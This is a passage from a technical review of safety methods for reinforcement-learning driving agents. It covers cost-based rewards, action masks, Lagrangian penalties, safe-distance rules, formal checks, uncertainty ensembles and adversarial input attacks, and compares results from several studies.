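The weight of 36 worked, but it has no economic meaning, so Pathare and colleagues removed it, along with the lane-change penalty. They then looked for other ways to help the agent learn from the actual costs.

One change divided the driver and energy costs of each step by the distance covered in it. A second of the driver's time had cost the same at any speed, but now cost about ten times as much at 2.39 m/s as at 25 m/s. Over a trip at constant speed, halving the speed therefore quadrupled the driver cost instead of doubling it. The share of drives that reached the target rose from 2.5 to 73.25 per cent, averaged over five trained agents. Almost a quarter of drives still ran out of time, so dividing by distance was much less effective than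 the weight of 36.

The other was a curriculum, a training plan that introduces the difficulties one at a time. For the first 700,000 steps, the agent learned to avoid hazards and limit the driver cost. Training then added the energy cost to the reward for the next 500,000 steps and the revenue for the last 500,000. Without division by distance, adding the energy cost cut the average speed from 11.4 to 3.8 m/s, and the agent never recovered. With division by distance, the speed fell only from 12.3 to 10.4 m/s, then rose to 14.2 m/s once the reward included revenue for arrival.

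The curriculum brought no clear gain over training on the full reward for the same 1.7 million steps. With division by distance, the two success rates differed by a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers tested only one order of stages, in which the incentive to reach the target came last and the collision penalty was €1,000 from the beginning, so the experiment does not rule out the plan Knox and colleagues suggested, in which the collision penalty starts low and rises. In her thesis, Pathare concludes that the cost-based reward remains harder to learn and less stable than the simple safety-focused one.

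### Penalties for risk before a crash

A collision penalty arrives only after the mistakes that led to the crash, so the agent has to work out which of them contributed to it. A designer can instead penalize dangerous situations as they develop. Abouelazm and colleagues did this by comparing the distance to other vehicles with the distance needed to stop in the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the ego vehicle first accelerates and then brakes gently. The penalty grows as the actual distance falls further below the required one. They also scaled every reward term to a similar range, so that its weight reflects its importance, and penalized collisions more heavily at higher speeds. Finally, they removed the penalty for running out of time so that the car was free to wait.

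They trained DQN agents at simulated intersections without traffic lights, with and without the risk term. The term cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of drives in the lightest of three traffic densities, and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent in the heaviest. But in the heaviest traffic, the car also left the road in 12.8 per cent of drives with the term and in none without it, so total failures fell by 11 percentage points, compared with 24 for collisions alone. The cars drove at about 3 m/s, and the balance could be different in motorway traffic.

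A simpler warning signal comes from a safety layer, a set of rules that rejects dangerous actions. In *A New Approach for Tactical Decision Making in Lane Changing*, Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure (2020) subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the layer rejected the agent's choice, such as a change into an occupied lane. The agent chose only lanes, and IDM controlled the speed. A collision subtracted 100 from the reward, while reaching the desired speed of 25 m/s added 100 and ended the episode.

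In traffic with 20 other vehicles and noisy measurements, the agent with this feedback reached its desired speed in 92 per cent of episodes, against 82 per cent for an agent without it. It came close to its final performance after about 250,000 training steps, while the second agent needed a million. However, the second agent also had no safety layer. Yavas and colleagues did not test an agent whose unsafe actions were blocked without a penalty, so the improvement may come more from the blocking than from the feedback.

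### Separate objectives with adjustable preferences

All these rewards fix the balance between speed, cost and safety before training. If wages or electricity prices change, the designer has to choose new weights and train again. In a preprint released in January 2026 and since revised, Pathare and colleagues kept three objectives apart instead:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \big(4.41\,A_t - 1000\,C_t,\;\; -C_{\text{dr}}\,\Delta t,\;\; -C_{\text{el}}\,e_t\big)$$

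The first objective is safety, which combines revenue on arrival ($A_t = 1$) with the cost of a collision ($C_t = 1$). The second is the driver's time, and the third is energy. A user gives each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the agent tries to maximize the weighted sum.

One network handles all weightings because it takes the weights as an input. For each action, it computes one score per objective, combines the three scores using the weights, and turns the results into probabilities. The researchers trained it with a version of PPO for 100 rounds of 10,000 steps. Before each round, a program estimated which weights gave the agent the most room to improve. Training then switched at random between those weights and earlier ones to keep the agent from forgetting what it had learned.

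The researchers tested the agent on a three-kilometre motorway with no other traffic, with medium traffic (seven vehicles within a 400-metre window around the truck) and with heavy traffic (13 vehicles). At each level they tried 500 evenly spaced weightings and ran five episodes with each. They then drew a Pareto front, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They plotted only policies that had no collisions in their five episodes, because costs stop accumulating after a crash, which makes the total misleadingly low if the crash comes early.

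| Traffic | Policies on the front | Arrived in all five drives | Average speed of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0–23.0 m/s |
| Medium | 22 | 11 | 19.4–22.1 m/s |
| Heavy | 17 | 5 | 18.4–20.5 m/s |

The Pareto front still includes very slow policies. In medium traffic, one policy averaged 1.41 m/s and never arrived. It stays on the front because no other policy used less energy, and the time limit caps its driver cost at €2.78. Its total cost of €2.90 per drive is lower than the €3.90 of the cheapest policy that always arrived, but the slow policy covered only 371 metres.

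The policies that always arrived differ little in cost. In medium traffic, the fastest of them costs €0.30 less in wages than the slowest but €0.38 more in electricity. The costs are plausible, since the cheapest successful policy on the empty road cost €3.74, close to the €3.68 that the researchers calculated for an ideal constant speed of 24 m/s.

The figures are much weaker evidence about safety. A policy that crashes in one drive out of ten still has a 59 per cent chance of completing five drives without a collision, so with 500 weightings to choose from, some risky policies could easily have passed. The plots also leave out every weighting that led to a crash, so they don't show how common crashes were. Some weightings even reward crashing, because when safety has a weight of zero, only the penalties count, and a collision stops them from accumulating.

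Another published measure, the average weighted return over 50 test weightings with none excluded, includes collisions. After 500,000 training steps it was −0.30 for the new method and −22.7 for an older one based on DQN. Energy and wages for a whole drive come to only a few euros, so the older method's average must include collisions. The new method's average is consistent with few or no collisions.

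Part of this safety comes from IDM and the rule that blocks lane changes into small gaps, not from the reward. When Pathare and colleagues removed the rule and trained for 500,000 steps in medium traffic, fewer collision-free policies remained on the front, and those that usually arrived had higher costs than with the rule. Both versions used the same penalty of €1,000 per collision.

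## Rules that block unsafe actions

A collision penalty makes an agent less likely to choose dangerous actions, but it does not rule them out. Many designers therefore add a rule that checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and blocks it if it could lead to a crash.

A program can easily block unsafe actions when the agent chooses from a short list. For each action, it calculates the ego vehicle's path over the next few seconds and compares it with the positions the other vehicles could reach. If the agent chooses from a continuous range of accelerations, the program can only test the proposed value and look for a substitute if that value fails.

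An action mask has a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each blocked one. A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value among those marked 1. With PPO, the program replaces the network's score for each blocked action with a large negative number before it turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the agent would have stayed in lane with probability 0.6, changed left with 0.3 and changed right with 0.1. If the mask blocks the left change because a car occupies that lane, the probabilities become 0.86, 0 and 0.14.

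### Masks, checks, takeovers and learned penalties

Some designers apply the rules from the first training step. Ye and colleagues kept their safety module active in training and driving. Pathare and colleagues masked unsafe lane changes while training their 2026 truck agent and got more collision-free driving styles than they did when training without the mask.

Masking actions during training prevents many crashes and pointless attempts. However, the agent never tries the blocked actions, so its Q-values for them remain guesses. If a DQN's training target includes one of these guesses, the network can overestimate the value of a dangerous situation because of an action that the mask would block. The program therefore has to exclude blocked actions when it computes the target as well as when it selects an action. The agent also comes to depend on the mask, because it never learns to avoid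 the blocked actions itself.

Liu and colleagues trained their agent without a mask and added rules only after training. They argue that even a trained agent sometimes picks a bad action because of noise in its observations or errors in its network, and that simple rules are easy to debug. One set of rules blocked lane changes while the car was moving slowly in the lane its route required, and raised the success rate from 83 to 84.5 per cent. A stricter set, which also kept the car out of cycle lanes and the oncoming lane, raised the success rate to 90 per cent at almost the same speed.

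A takeover system replaces the agent instead of limiting which actions it can choose. When the situation becomes dangerous, a rule-based driver such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the car until the danger has passed. This works only if the rule-based driver suits the situation. The agent's uncertainty can also trigger the takeover, as in Hoel and colleagues' 2020 system.

A fourth approach leaves every action available and learns how heavily to penalize danger. The designer defines a cost for dangerous situations and sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost $J_C$. The agent should earn the highest expected reward $J_R$ that respects this limit. The Lagrangian method combines the two into one quantity:

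$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is an adjustable penalty. After each round of learning, the program updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d),\ 0\big)$$

With a limit of 5, a measured cost of 8 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01, the penalty rises by 0.03. If the cost then drops to 4, the penalty falls by 0.01. The designer sets the limit at an acceptable level of danger, and training finds the penalty that achieves it.

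Xu and colleagues used a version that also responds to the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing, which reduces swings in the penalty. They counted every tenth of a second in which the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was below 2.7 seconds. They set the limit on this count to zero, so in practice the penalty could only rise during training.

This agent was compared with one that received a fixed penalty of 200 for each collision. Each agent drove 400 episodes at three traffic densities on a two-lane road in SUMO.

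| Vehicles per kilometre | Learned penalty | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 (as in training) | 0% | 1% |
| 18 | 0.75% | 2.5% |

The percentages are collision rates, equivalent to 3 crashes against 14 in 1,200 drives. The agent with the learned penalty was also slightly faster at every density, so its lower collision rate did not come from driving more slowly. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the test traffic, but the comparison appears to rest on one trained agent per method. The two agents also received different warnings, since only one was penalized for a short time to collision.

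A limit on average cost can still allow individual crashes. Krasowski's (2024) doctoral dissertation argues that rewards and constraints achieve safety only "in expectation" and guarantee nothing in situations unlike those in training. A rule that checks each action can offer a stronger guarantee, provided that it correctly identifies the unsafe ones.

### The safe distance

Most such rules use the condition behind SUMO's Krauss model: a vehicle must be able to stop behind a leader that brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the follower drives at speed $v_f$, reacts after a time $t_r$ and brakes at $b_f$, while the leader drives at $v_l$ and brakes at $b_l$. Solving the condition for the gap gives a minimum of

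$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_f t_r + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

This is the reaction distance plus the difference between the two stopping distances.

If a truck is travelling at 25 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, the truck takes 1 second to react, and both brake at 6 m/s², the truck covers 25 metres before it brakes and 52.1 metres while braking. The car stops after 33.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore 25 + 52.1 − 33.3 = 43.8 metres.

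The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates and reaction time. If the car can brake at 9 m/s² and the truck still only at 6, the distance rises to 55 metres. If both brake at 11.5 m/s² and the reaction time is 0.32 seconds, it falls to 18 metres. Xu and colleagues' cost starts at an even smaller gap, 13.5 metres for the same two speeds. It never applies to a car following at exactly its leader's speed, however small the gap, although their reward separately penalizes gaps under 25 metres.

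The formula compares only the vehicles' stopping positions. If the follower can brake harder than the leader, the two can collide while both are still moving, even if the follower keeps the distance the formula gives. Suppose a car at 25 m/s that can brake at 9 m/s² follows a truck at 20 m/s that can brake at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a distance of 9.7 metres. But the gap shrinks by 7 metres during the one-second reaction time and by another 8.1 metres before the car has slowed to the truck's speed, so the car needs 15.1 metres. A complete rule has to detect this case and use the larger distance.

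### Three gaps in a lane change

A lane change involves more than one leader, and the vehicle occupies both lanes for part of the manoeuvre. The filter in Pathare and colleagues' 2026 system therefore checks three gaps:

- **The vehicle ahead in the present lane.** The gap must stay large enough until the truck has completely left the lane.
- **The vehicle ahead in the target lane.** The gap must be large enough when the truck enters the lane and again when the lane change ends.
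- **The vehicle behind in the target lane.** It must have enough room at the moment the truck enters.

With 3.2-metre lanes and a sideways speed of 0.8 m/s, the side of a truck 2.5 metres wide crosses the lane marking after 0.4 seconds, and the truck has left the old lane after 3.6 seconds. In that time, a truck at 25 m/s gains almost 18 metres on a car at 20 m/s. If the truck still needed a 44-metre gap when it left the old lane, it would have to start the lane change at least 62 metres behind the car. A truck that gets closer than this before changing lanes therefore has to brake before it can overtake.

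Pathare and colleagues take the required gap from IDM instead of the stopping-distance formula. IDM's gaps can be much larger, such as the 99 metres that Hoel and colleagues' settings give at these speeds. However, the published conditions are less strict than they appear because they measure distances between front bumpers without subtracting the length of the vehicle in front. This matters most for a car behind the truck, since the truck's length is counted as part of the gap.

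The filter also assumes that every vehicle keeps its speed during the lane change, so the margin in the required gap has to allow for any braking. The three conditions do not cover a car that moves into the same space from the far lane.

### Checks with formal guarantees

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause a collision as long as stated assumptions hold. In 2018, Mirchevska and colleagues combined a DQN for lane changes with formal verification. Their program tests actions from highest Q-value to lowest and executes only the first one that passes.

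*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) considers many possible movements of the surrounding cars, not only hard braking. For each surrounding car, the program calculates the region of road that the car could occupy during each short time interval, given its physical limits and the traffic rules. In two seconds, a car driving at 20 m/s that can brake at 11.5 m/s² could stop after 17 metres or travel 40 metres or more. The region includes both positions and everything between them.

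The agent chooses between changing left, changing right and continuing in its lane. A planner turns each action into many candidate paths of up to 2.7 seconds, discards those the car could not physically follow, and selects the best of the rest. It then adds full braking to the end of that path to check that the car could still stop safely, though the car does not carry out this braking. The action passes if the car never overlaps with another car's region.

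If no action passes the safety check, an adaptive cruise controller takes over and keeps a safe distance in the current lane for as long as necessary. Each approved path ends in a situation from which the car can stay safe, so with this fallback the agent always has a safe option.

Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested PPO agents on recordings of German motorways. They removed one car from each recording, and the agent had to reach that car's final position about 12.5 seconds later. Agents with a safety check that blocked unsafe actions caused no collisions in training or testing. They also learned faster than agents without the check, which needed three million training steps. Blocking unsafe actions did not distort learning, because PPO updates its policy using only actions the agent has taken, and all of those had passed the check.

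The guarantee covers only collisions that the ego vehicle causes. It does not cover a recorded car driving into the ego vehicle from behind, which may happen here as it did in Yildirim and colleagues' tests. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the approach to town traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, with checks for crossing intersections as well as changing lanes.

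A check that considers every movement other vehicles could make is cautious. The regions those vehicles could reach grow with time, and in dense traffic they soon fill the gaps that a human driver would use. A check that looks further ahead therefore blocks more actions, including many that would have been safe.

### A language model as collision predictor

A predictor trained on examples of crashes could be less cautious, because its estimates would reflect what usually happens rather than everything that could happen. *SARAD* uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as such a predictor. The researchers trained it on 40,000 pairs of situations and actions from highway-env, half from the last three frames before a collision and half from moments without danger. The model estimates the probability that an action will lead to a collision. If the probability exceeds a threshold, fixed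 rules take over and trigger emergency braking, lane keeping or a larger distance.

The predictor mainly makes training safer. In *SARAD*, a larger language model suggests actions where an ordinary DQN would try random ones, and the predictor screens these suggestions. The share of suggested actions falls as training proceeds, which also limits the delay from running language models.

The results give the average length of an episode, which ends after 40 seconds or at a collision, but no collision rate. In the second half of training, the average was 24.9 with the language-model predictor, 24.4 with a conventional statistical predictor and 23.3 for a plain DQN. If these are simulated seconds, as seems likely from the reward totals, at least 38 per cent of episodes with the language-model predictor ended in a crash. The agent still took some random actions in this phase, so it may have driven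 better once training was finished. The gain over the conventional predictor is small, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs.

A learned predictor also cannot guarantee safety. It learns from past collisions in the simulator and may miss a type of crash that was rare among them.

### Eleven networks in CARLA

Yan and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these approaches in June 2026, when they tested masks, takeover and a Lagrangian method in the same simulator. Their own system starts from the safe distance and checks the vehicle ahead and the vehicle behind in both the current lane and the next lane. Its formulas cover the case where the follower brakes harder than the leader.

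The four results determine which actions the car may take. Their 16 combinations reduce to eight because the car may change lanes only if both gaps in the next lane are safe.

| Gap ahead | Gap behind | Next lane | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | All four |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Faster, slower, idle |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Faster, idle, lane change |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Faster, idle |
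| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Slower, lane change |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Slower |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Lane change |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Idle |

In the last row, one car is too close ahead, another is too close behind and there is no room alongside. The table then allows only "idle", which keeps the present speed. This is a weakness, because "idle" remains only after the other rules have excluded every other action, and it has not been proven safe.

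The same checks determine the reward through a reward machine, a small diagram of states that specifies the reward for each. It has four states: keeping lane with a safe gap ahead, keeping lane without one, changing lane with all four gaps safe, and changing lane with at least one unsafe. The agent earns its speed divided by a target speed in the two safe states and nothing in the other two.

The target speed is normally the speed limit of 10 m/s. If the car ahead is close and any of the four gaps is unsafe, the target drops to that car's speed. So an agent following a car at 5 m/s while traffic blocks the next lane receives a reward of 1 per step instead of 0.5, which gives it less reason to force its way into that lane.

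The mask uses up to 11 separate DQNs. One chooses among all four actions, four choose among three, and six choose between two. If the first network's choice is unsafe, the program uses the network that lacks that action. If the second choice is also unsafe, it uses the network that lacks both, and if the third is unsafe too, it takes the one remaining action. An ordinary mask would take the next-best action from the first network. The separate networks are meant to avoid the instability that can arise when control switches between a learned policy and a different kind of controller.

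Another part of the system, which Yan and colleagues call mapping, adapts the two-lane rules to other roads. For instance, it treats a three-lane road as two pairs of lanes. It also treats a vehicle near the lane marking as relevant to both lanes, so the rules can respond when a car starts to cut in.

The table gives the share of test drives without a collision. In the adversarial tests, some cars in the next lane forced their way across when the ego vehicle came within a set distance of at most 10 metres. The probability of this was one in nine for aggressive drivers, one in 27 for cautious drivers and zero for normal drivers.

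| Method | Two-lane | Merging | Exiting | Two-lane, adversarial | Merging, adversarial | Exiting, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 8.6% | 97.3% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 62.0% | 27.5% |
| Takeover by IDM | 89.1% | 48.2% | 97.8% | 78.1% | 85.3% | 75.1% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 96.9% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 37.9% | 48.7% | 64.2% |
| Safe-action checking | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 38.0% | 89.7% | 66.6% |
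| Checking with mapping | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 85.8% |
| Yan and colleagues' system | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% | 95.4% | 92.7% |

Yan and colleagues took a simple safe-action check from Mirchevska and colleagues' 2018 agent. In ordinary two-lane traffic, it was as safe as the system with 11 networks. Both also trained without a collision, while the plain DQN crashed in every training episode.

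Takeover did worst in merging, where more than half the drives ended in a collision. This may be because IDM responds to the car ahead in its own lane, while a merging car must also fit between two cars in the next lane. In the exit task, takeover avoided collisions in 97.8 per cent of drives but took the exit in only 0.1 per cent. Yan and colleagues' system took the exit in 80.2 per cent of drives, and simple checking in 42.3 per cent.

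The two checking methods differed most in the adversarial two-lane test, where simple checking fell to 38 per cent but reached 87.5 per cent with the mapping added. Much of this recovery probably comes from counting a car near the marking as being in both lanes. When Yan and colleagues removed the reward machine from their system but kept the mapping and the 11 networks, it scored 87.1 per cent, almost the same as simple checking with the mapping. The extra networks therefore showed no safety benefit on their own, and a designer could get most of the protection from a single network and a better rule.

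Some results seem to vary widely between trained agents. Takeover, for example, had far fewer collisions in adversarial merging than in ordinary merging, although the traffic was more dangerous. The plain DQN is also a weak baseline, so the gap between 8.6 and 100 per cent probably exaggerates the value of the safety rules. The plain DQN crashed in 91 per cent of ordinary two-lane drives, compared with 14 per cent for the worst of Hoel and colleagues' 2018 agents.

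On a three-lane road, Yan and colleagues' system had no collisions in ordinary traffic and averaged 7.3 m/s. With forced lane changes, it collided in 13.4 per cent of episodes. Yan and colleagues conclude that the method stays collision-free in training and deployment, but their tests support this only for ordinary traffic.

Although the title refers to highway driving, the ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 m/s. A car braking at 6 m/s² stops from 10 m/s in 8.3 metres. From a motorway speed of 25 m/s it needs 52 metres, which is more than the system's 50-metre detection range. The tests therefore do not show whether the system would be equally safe at motorway speed.

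### What a guarantee assumes

Every safe distance depends on assumed braking limits. The 18-metre distance above uses Krasowski and colleagues' limit of 11.5 m/s² for all vehicles, based on mid-size cars, and their reaction time of 0.32 seconds. If a wet road limits both vehicles to 6 m/s², the follower needs 27 metres, so a check that still assumes 11.5 m/s² allows gaps up to 9 metres too short. It can also allow gaps that are too short on a dry road when a loaded truck follows a car. A designer can assume weak brakes for the ego vehicle and strong ones for all others, but this makes the required gaps much longer.

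Other drivers' behaviour is harder to bound. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) predicts all "acceptable" behaviour, as defined by formalized traffic rules. A driver who breaks one of these rules can leave the predicted region. Without the rules, the prediction would have to include a car in the next lane swerving into the ego vehicle at any moment, and hardly any motorway driving would pass the check. The guarantee therefore has to exclude some collisions for which the other driver is responsible.

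The checks also need accurate measurements. Yan and colleagues read every vehicle's true position and speed from the simulator. In the 44-metre example, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s shortens the calculated safe distance by 3.4 metres. The calculation also leaves out any vehicle that the sensors miss. Koschi and Althoff address part of this problem by accounting for road users who could be hidden from view, which again makes the car more cautious.

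Finally, at least one safe action must remain after the unsafe ones are blocked. Krasowski and colleagues' fallback can provide one if the drive starts in a safe situation and other drivers behave as assumed. A sudden cut-in can leave the car with no safe action. At the speeds Yan and colleagues use, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs to be about 7.5 metres behind one travelling at 5 m/s, assuming equal brakes and a reaction time of one simulation step. A car that cuts in a few metres ahead leaves a smaller gap, and no available action can widen it to the required distance at once.

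Giving the agent more actions can sometimes help. Ye and colleagues added one that aborts a lane change and returns the car to its original lane, which the agent can use if the gap ahead closes partway through the change.

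## Traffic that differs from the training traffic

Safety rules can fail when other drivers break the assumptions behind them, as the forced lane changes in Yan and colleagues' tests did. A trained network has a similar weakness because it may be used in traffic that differs from its training traffic. Some researchers try to make the agent detect unfamiliar situations, while others make the training traffic more varied so that fewer situations are unfamiliar.

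### Why a network always returns an action

A DQN picks the action with the highest Q-value. It computes Q-values for any input, and these values don't show whether the training data included anything similar. Hoel and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent trained on a one-way motorway would still choose an action, without any warning, if it encountered oncoming traffic.

In that study, the network receives each car's speed relative to the truck, divided by 20 m/s. The cars' desired speeds in training ranged from 15 to 35 m/s, so for a truck at its top speed of 25 m/s this input normally lay between −0.5 and 0.5. A stationary car gives −1.25, and a car at 55 m/s gives 1.5. Training never corrected the network's Q-values for such inputs, so they are extrapolations and may be badly wrong.

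Simulated drivers that follow one formula narrow the agent's experience further. The 25 cars in that simulation all used SUMO's standard driver model with different desired speeds, and none of them ever broke down. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with predictable, cooperative IDM traffic. An agent trained in it can learn to exploit the formula, for example by cutting in wherever the formula will make the other car brake. A test in the same traffic cannot expose this habit, because it works there too.

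### Ten networks with fixed random priors

In 2020, Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks instead of one and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The Q-value from network $k$ has two parts:

$$Q_k = f_k + \beta\,p_k$$

Training adjusts the weights of the first part, $f_k$. The second part, $p_k$, called the prior, has the same structure, but its random weights never change. The factor $\beta$, here 50, sets the prior's influence.

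In familiar situations, training has adjusted each $f_k$ so that the sum of $f_k$ and its prior fits the rewards the agent has received. Each $f_k$ compensates for its own prior, so the ten sums nearly agree. In an unfamiliar situation, no $f_k$ has learned to compensate, and the sums spread out because the priors differ. The networks also learn from different data, since each new experience enters each network's memory with probability one half. One randomly chosen network selects the actions in each training episode, which varies the actions enough that the agent needs no purely random ones.

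After training, the agent divides the standard deviation of the ten Q-values for each action by their mean. This ratio is the coefficient of variation:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q_1,\dots,Q_{10}}{\text{mean of } Q_1,\dots,Q_{10}}$$

The agent takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those with a ratio below 0.02. If no action has a ratio that low, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s². The researchers set the threshold after watching test drives in familiar traffic, where the ratio for the chosen action settled at about 0.01 after four million training steps.

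The ratio depends on the mean as well as the disagreement. A standard deviation of 0.8 passes if the mean is 80 (a ratio of 0.01) but fails if the mean is 30 (0.027). The agent is therefore more cautious in scenes where the expected reward is low, even if its networks disagree no more than usual.

### A stopped vehicle and a speeding car

Hoel and colleagues first compared the ensemble with an ordinary DQN in familiar traffic, running 100 test episodes after every 50,000 training steps. Both agents soon learned to brake and complete every episode without a collision, but the DQN occasionally collided later in training. The ensemble earned slightly more reward and varied less. The uncertainty threshold that triggers the fallback action was switched off in these tests, so the steadier driving came from the ten networks and their way of exploring.

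The researchers then put agents trained for five million steps into situations that training had not included. With oncoming vehicles, the coefficient of variation was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

In one scenario, the truck was driving at 25 m/s in the right-hand lane towards a vehicle stopped 300 metres ahead, and slower vehicles in the middle lane blocked any lane change. The DQN braked too late to avoid a collision. The ensemble also gave its highest mean Q-value to keeping its speed while the stopped vehicle was far away, and acting on that estimate would have caused a collision. But as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the uncertainty rose above the threshold and the truck braked hard, early enough to avoid a collision.

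In the other scenario, the truck is behind a slow vehicle while a car approaches from behind at 55 m/s (198 km/h) in the lane to the left. The DQN changed lanes to overtake, and the car hit the truck. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but with a coefficient of variation above 0.025, compared with about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently. The truck therefore stayed in its lane, braked gently and changed lanes after the car had passed.

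These are single illustrative scenarios, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does. The margin in the second was small, and a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change. Slowing down also helps the truck in both scenarios. If the speeding car had come up behind in the truck's own lane, hard braking would have made matters worse. A stricter threshold triggers hard braking more often, and the study does not report how often this would happen in ordinary traffic.

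Training the ensemble for five million steps took 72 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 36 hours for the DQN. The ensemble has ten networks, but training took only twice as long because they trained in parallel.

### Chance in the traffic and gaps in the agent's knowledge

Ten networks can agree about an action that is still dangerous, because the 2020 ensemble measures only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of experience and which more training can reduce. It doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the traffic itself. If a building hides a side road, for example, all ten networks may correctly estimate that a car emerges one time in ten, and further training won't change that.

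Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, measured both. Each of their ten networks estimates the whole range of possible returns for an action instead of only the average. It receives a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the matching quantile $Z_{k,\tau}$. For $\tau = 0.05$, that is the return that only 5 per cent of outcomes fall below. The agent trusts a decision if it passes two tests:

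$$\text{Var}_\tau\big[\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}]\big] < \sigma_a^2, \qquad \text{Var}_k\big[\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big] < \sigma_e^2$$

The left-hand test averages over the networks to measure how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the right-hand test averages over the outcomes to measure how much the networks disagree. Both tests use the spread itself rather than its ratio to the mean.

The experiments take place at intersections, not on motorways. The agent drives a 12-metre truck towards a crossing with blocked views. Each second it chooses "stop", "cruise" or "go", and IDM converts the choice into an acceleration. The reward is 10 for crossing and −10 for a collision. If a decision fails either test, the truck stops before the intersection, provided it still can. The crossing cars do not react to the truck, so collisions are more frequent than they would be if the drivers braked.

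In sparse traffic, a DQN crashed in 10.7 per cent of episodes because it drove through at full speed whenever it saw no other car. The reward favours this behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, arriving eight seconds later reduces the value of the 10 points for arriving to about 6.6, whereas driving fast and crashing 10.7 per cent of the time is worth about 7.9. A single quantile network trained to maximize the average of the worst half of outcomes crashed in 0.1 per cent of episodes, but it took an average of 24.0 seconds to cross, compared with 15.9 for the DQN.

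The dense-traffic results are averages over five trained copies of each agent, with 1,000 test episodes per copy.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| One quantile network | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ten ordinary networks with priors | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ten quantile networks, no thresholds | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ten quantile networks, $\sigma_a$ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
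| Ten quantile networks, $\sigma_a$ = 1.5 and $\sigma_e$ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| Ten quantile networks, $\sigma_a$ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Without thresholds, the ten quantile networks were about as quick as the DQN and had less than a quarter of its collisions. Together, the thresholds eliminated the rest but added considerable time. If the only possible outcomes are +10 and −10 and discounting is ignored, a limit of $\sigma_a$ = 1.5 rejects any action with a collision risk above about 0.6 per cent. Adding the limit on disagreement eliminated the last collisions and took less than two extra seconds, so even familiar traffic contained rare situations that the networks had not learned well.

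To test the truck in unfamiliar traffic, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 m/s, the maximum in training, to 25 m/s. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions rose considerably. A strict limit kept them close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck kept waiting. This test provides stronger evidence than the two motorway scenarios because it covers many episodes at several speeds. However, a truck can wait safely at a stop line but not in moving motorway traffic.

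The quantile ensemble took 96 hours to train for three million steps, compared with 12 hours for the DQN. But the designer can adjust both limits after training, whereas an agent trained on its worst outcomes needs retraining for every new level of caution. Replacing highly uncertain learned decisions with those of a more stable baseline policy is now an established option, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

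### Noisy measurements, denser traffic and deliberate attacks

An agent can also fail in familiar traffic if its measurements are wrong. The harshest test is an adversarial attack, which changes the inputs in the way most likely to mislead the network. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, attacked a DQN with the five usual actions of highway-env, using the fast gradient sign method:

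$$s_{\text{adv}} = s + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_s J\big)$$

The gradient of the loss $J$ shows whether raising or lowering each input number would increase the loss. The attack then shifts each number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

The researchers also tested three filters meant to repair the observation before it reaches the network. One adds random noise, one uses a small network trained to reconstruct normal observations, and one keeps only the dominant patterns in the data. The researchers ran 100 episodes per condition.

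| Condition | Collision rate, motorway | Collision rate, merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 1% |
| Attack, no filter | 50% | 69% |
| Attack, best single filter | 24% | 39% |
| Attack, average of all three filters | 9% | 2% |

Adding random noise to the attacked motorway observations halved the collision rate to 25 per cent. This suggests that the direction of the errors does more damage than their size, and that ordinary sensor noise is therefore less dangerous than the attack. The result for the combined filters may be too favourable, because the attack targeted only the network and an attacker who knew about the filters could take them into account.

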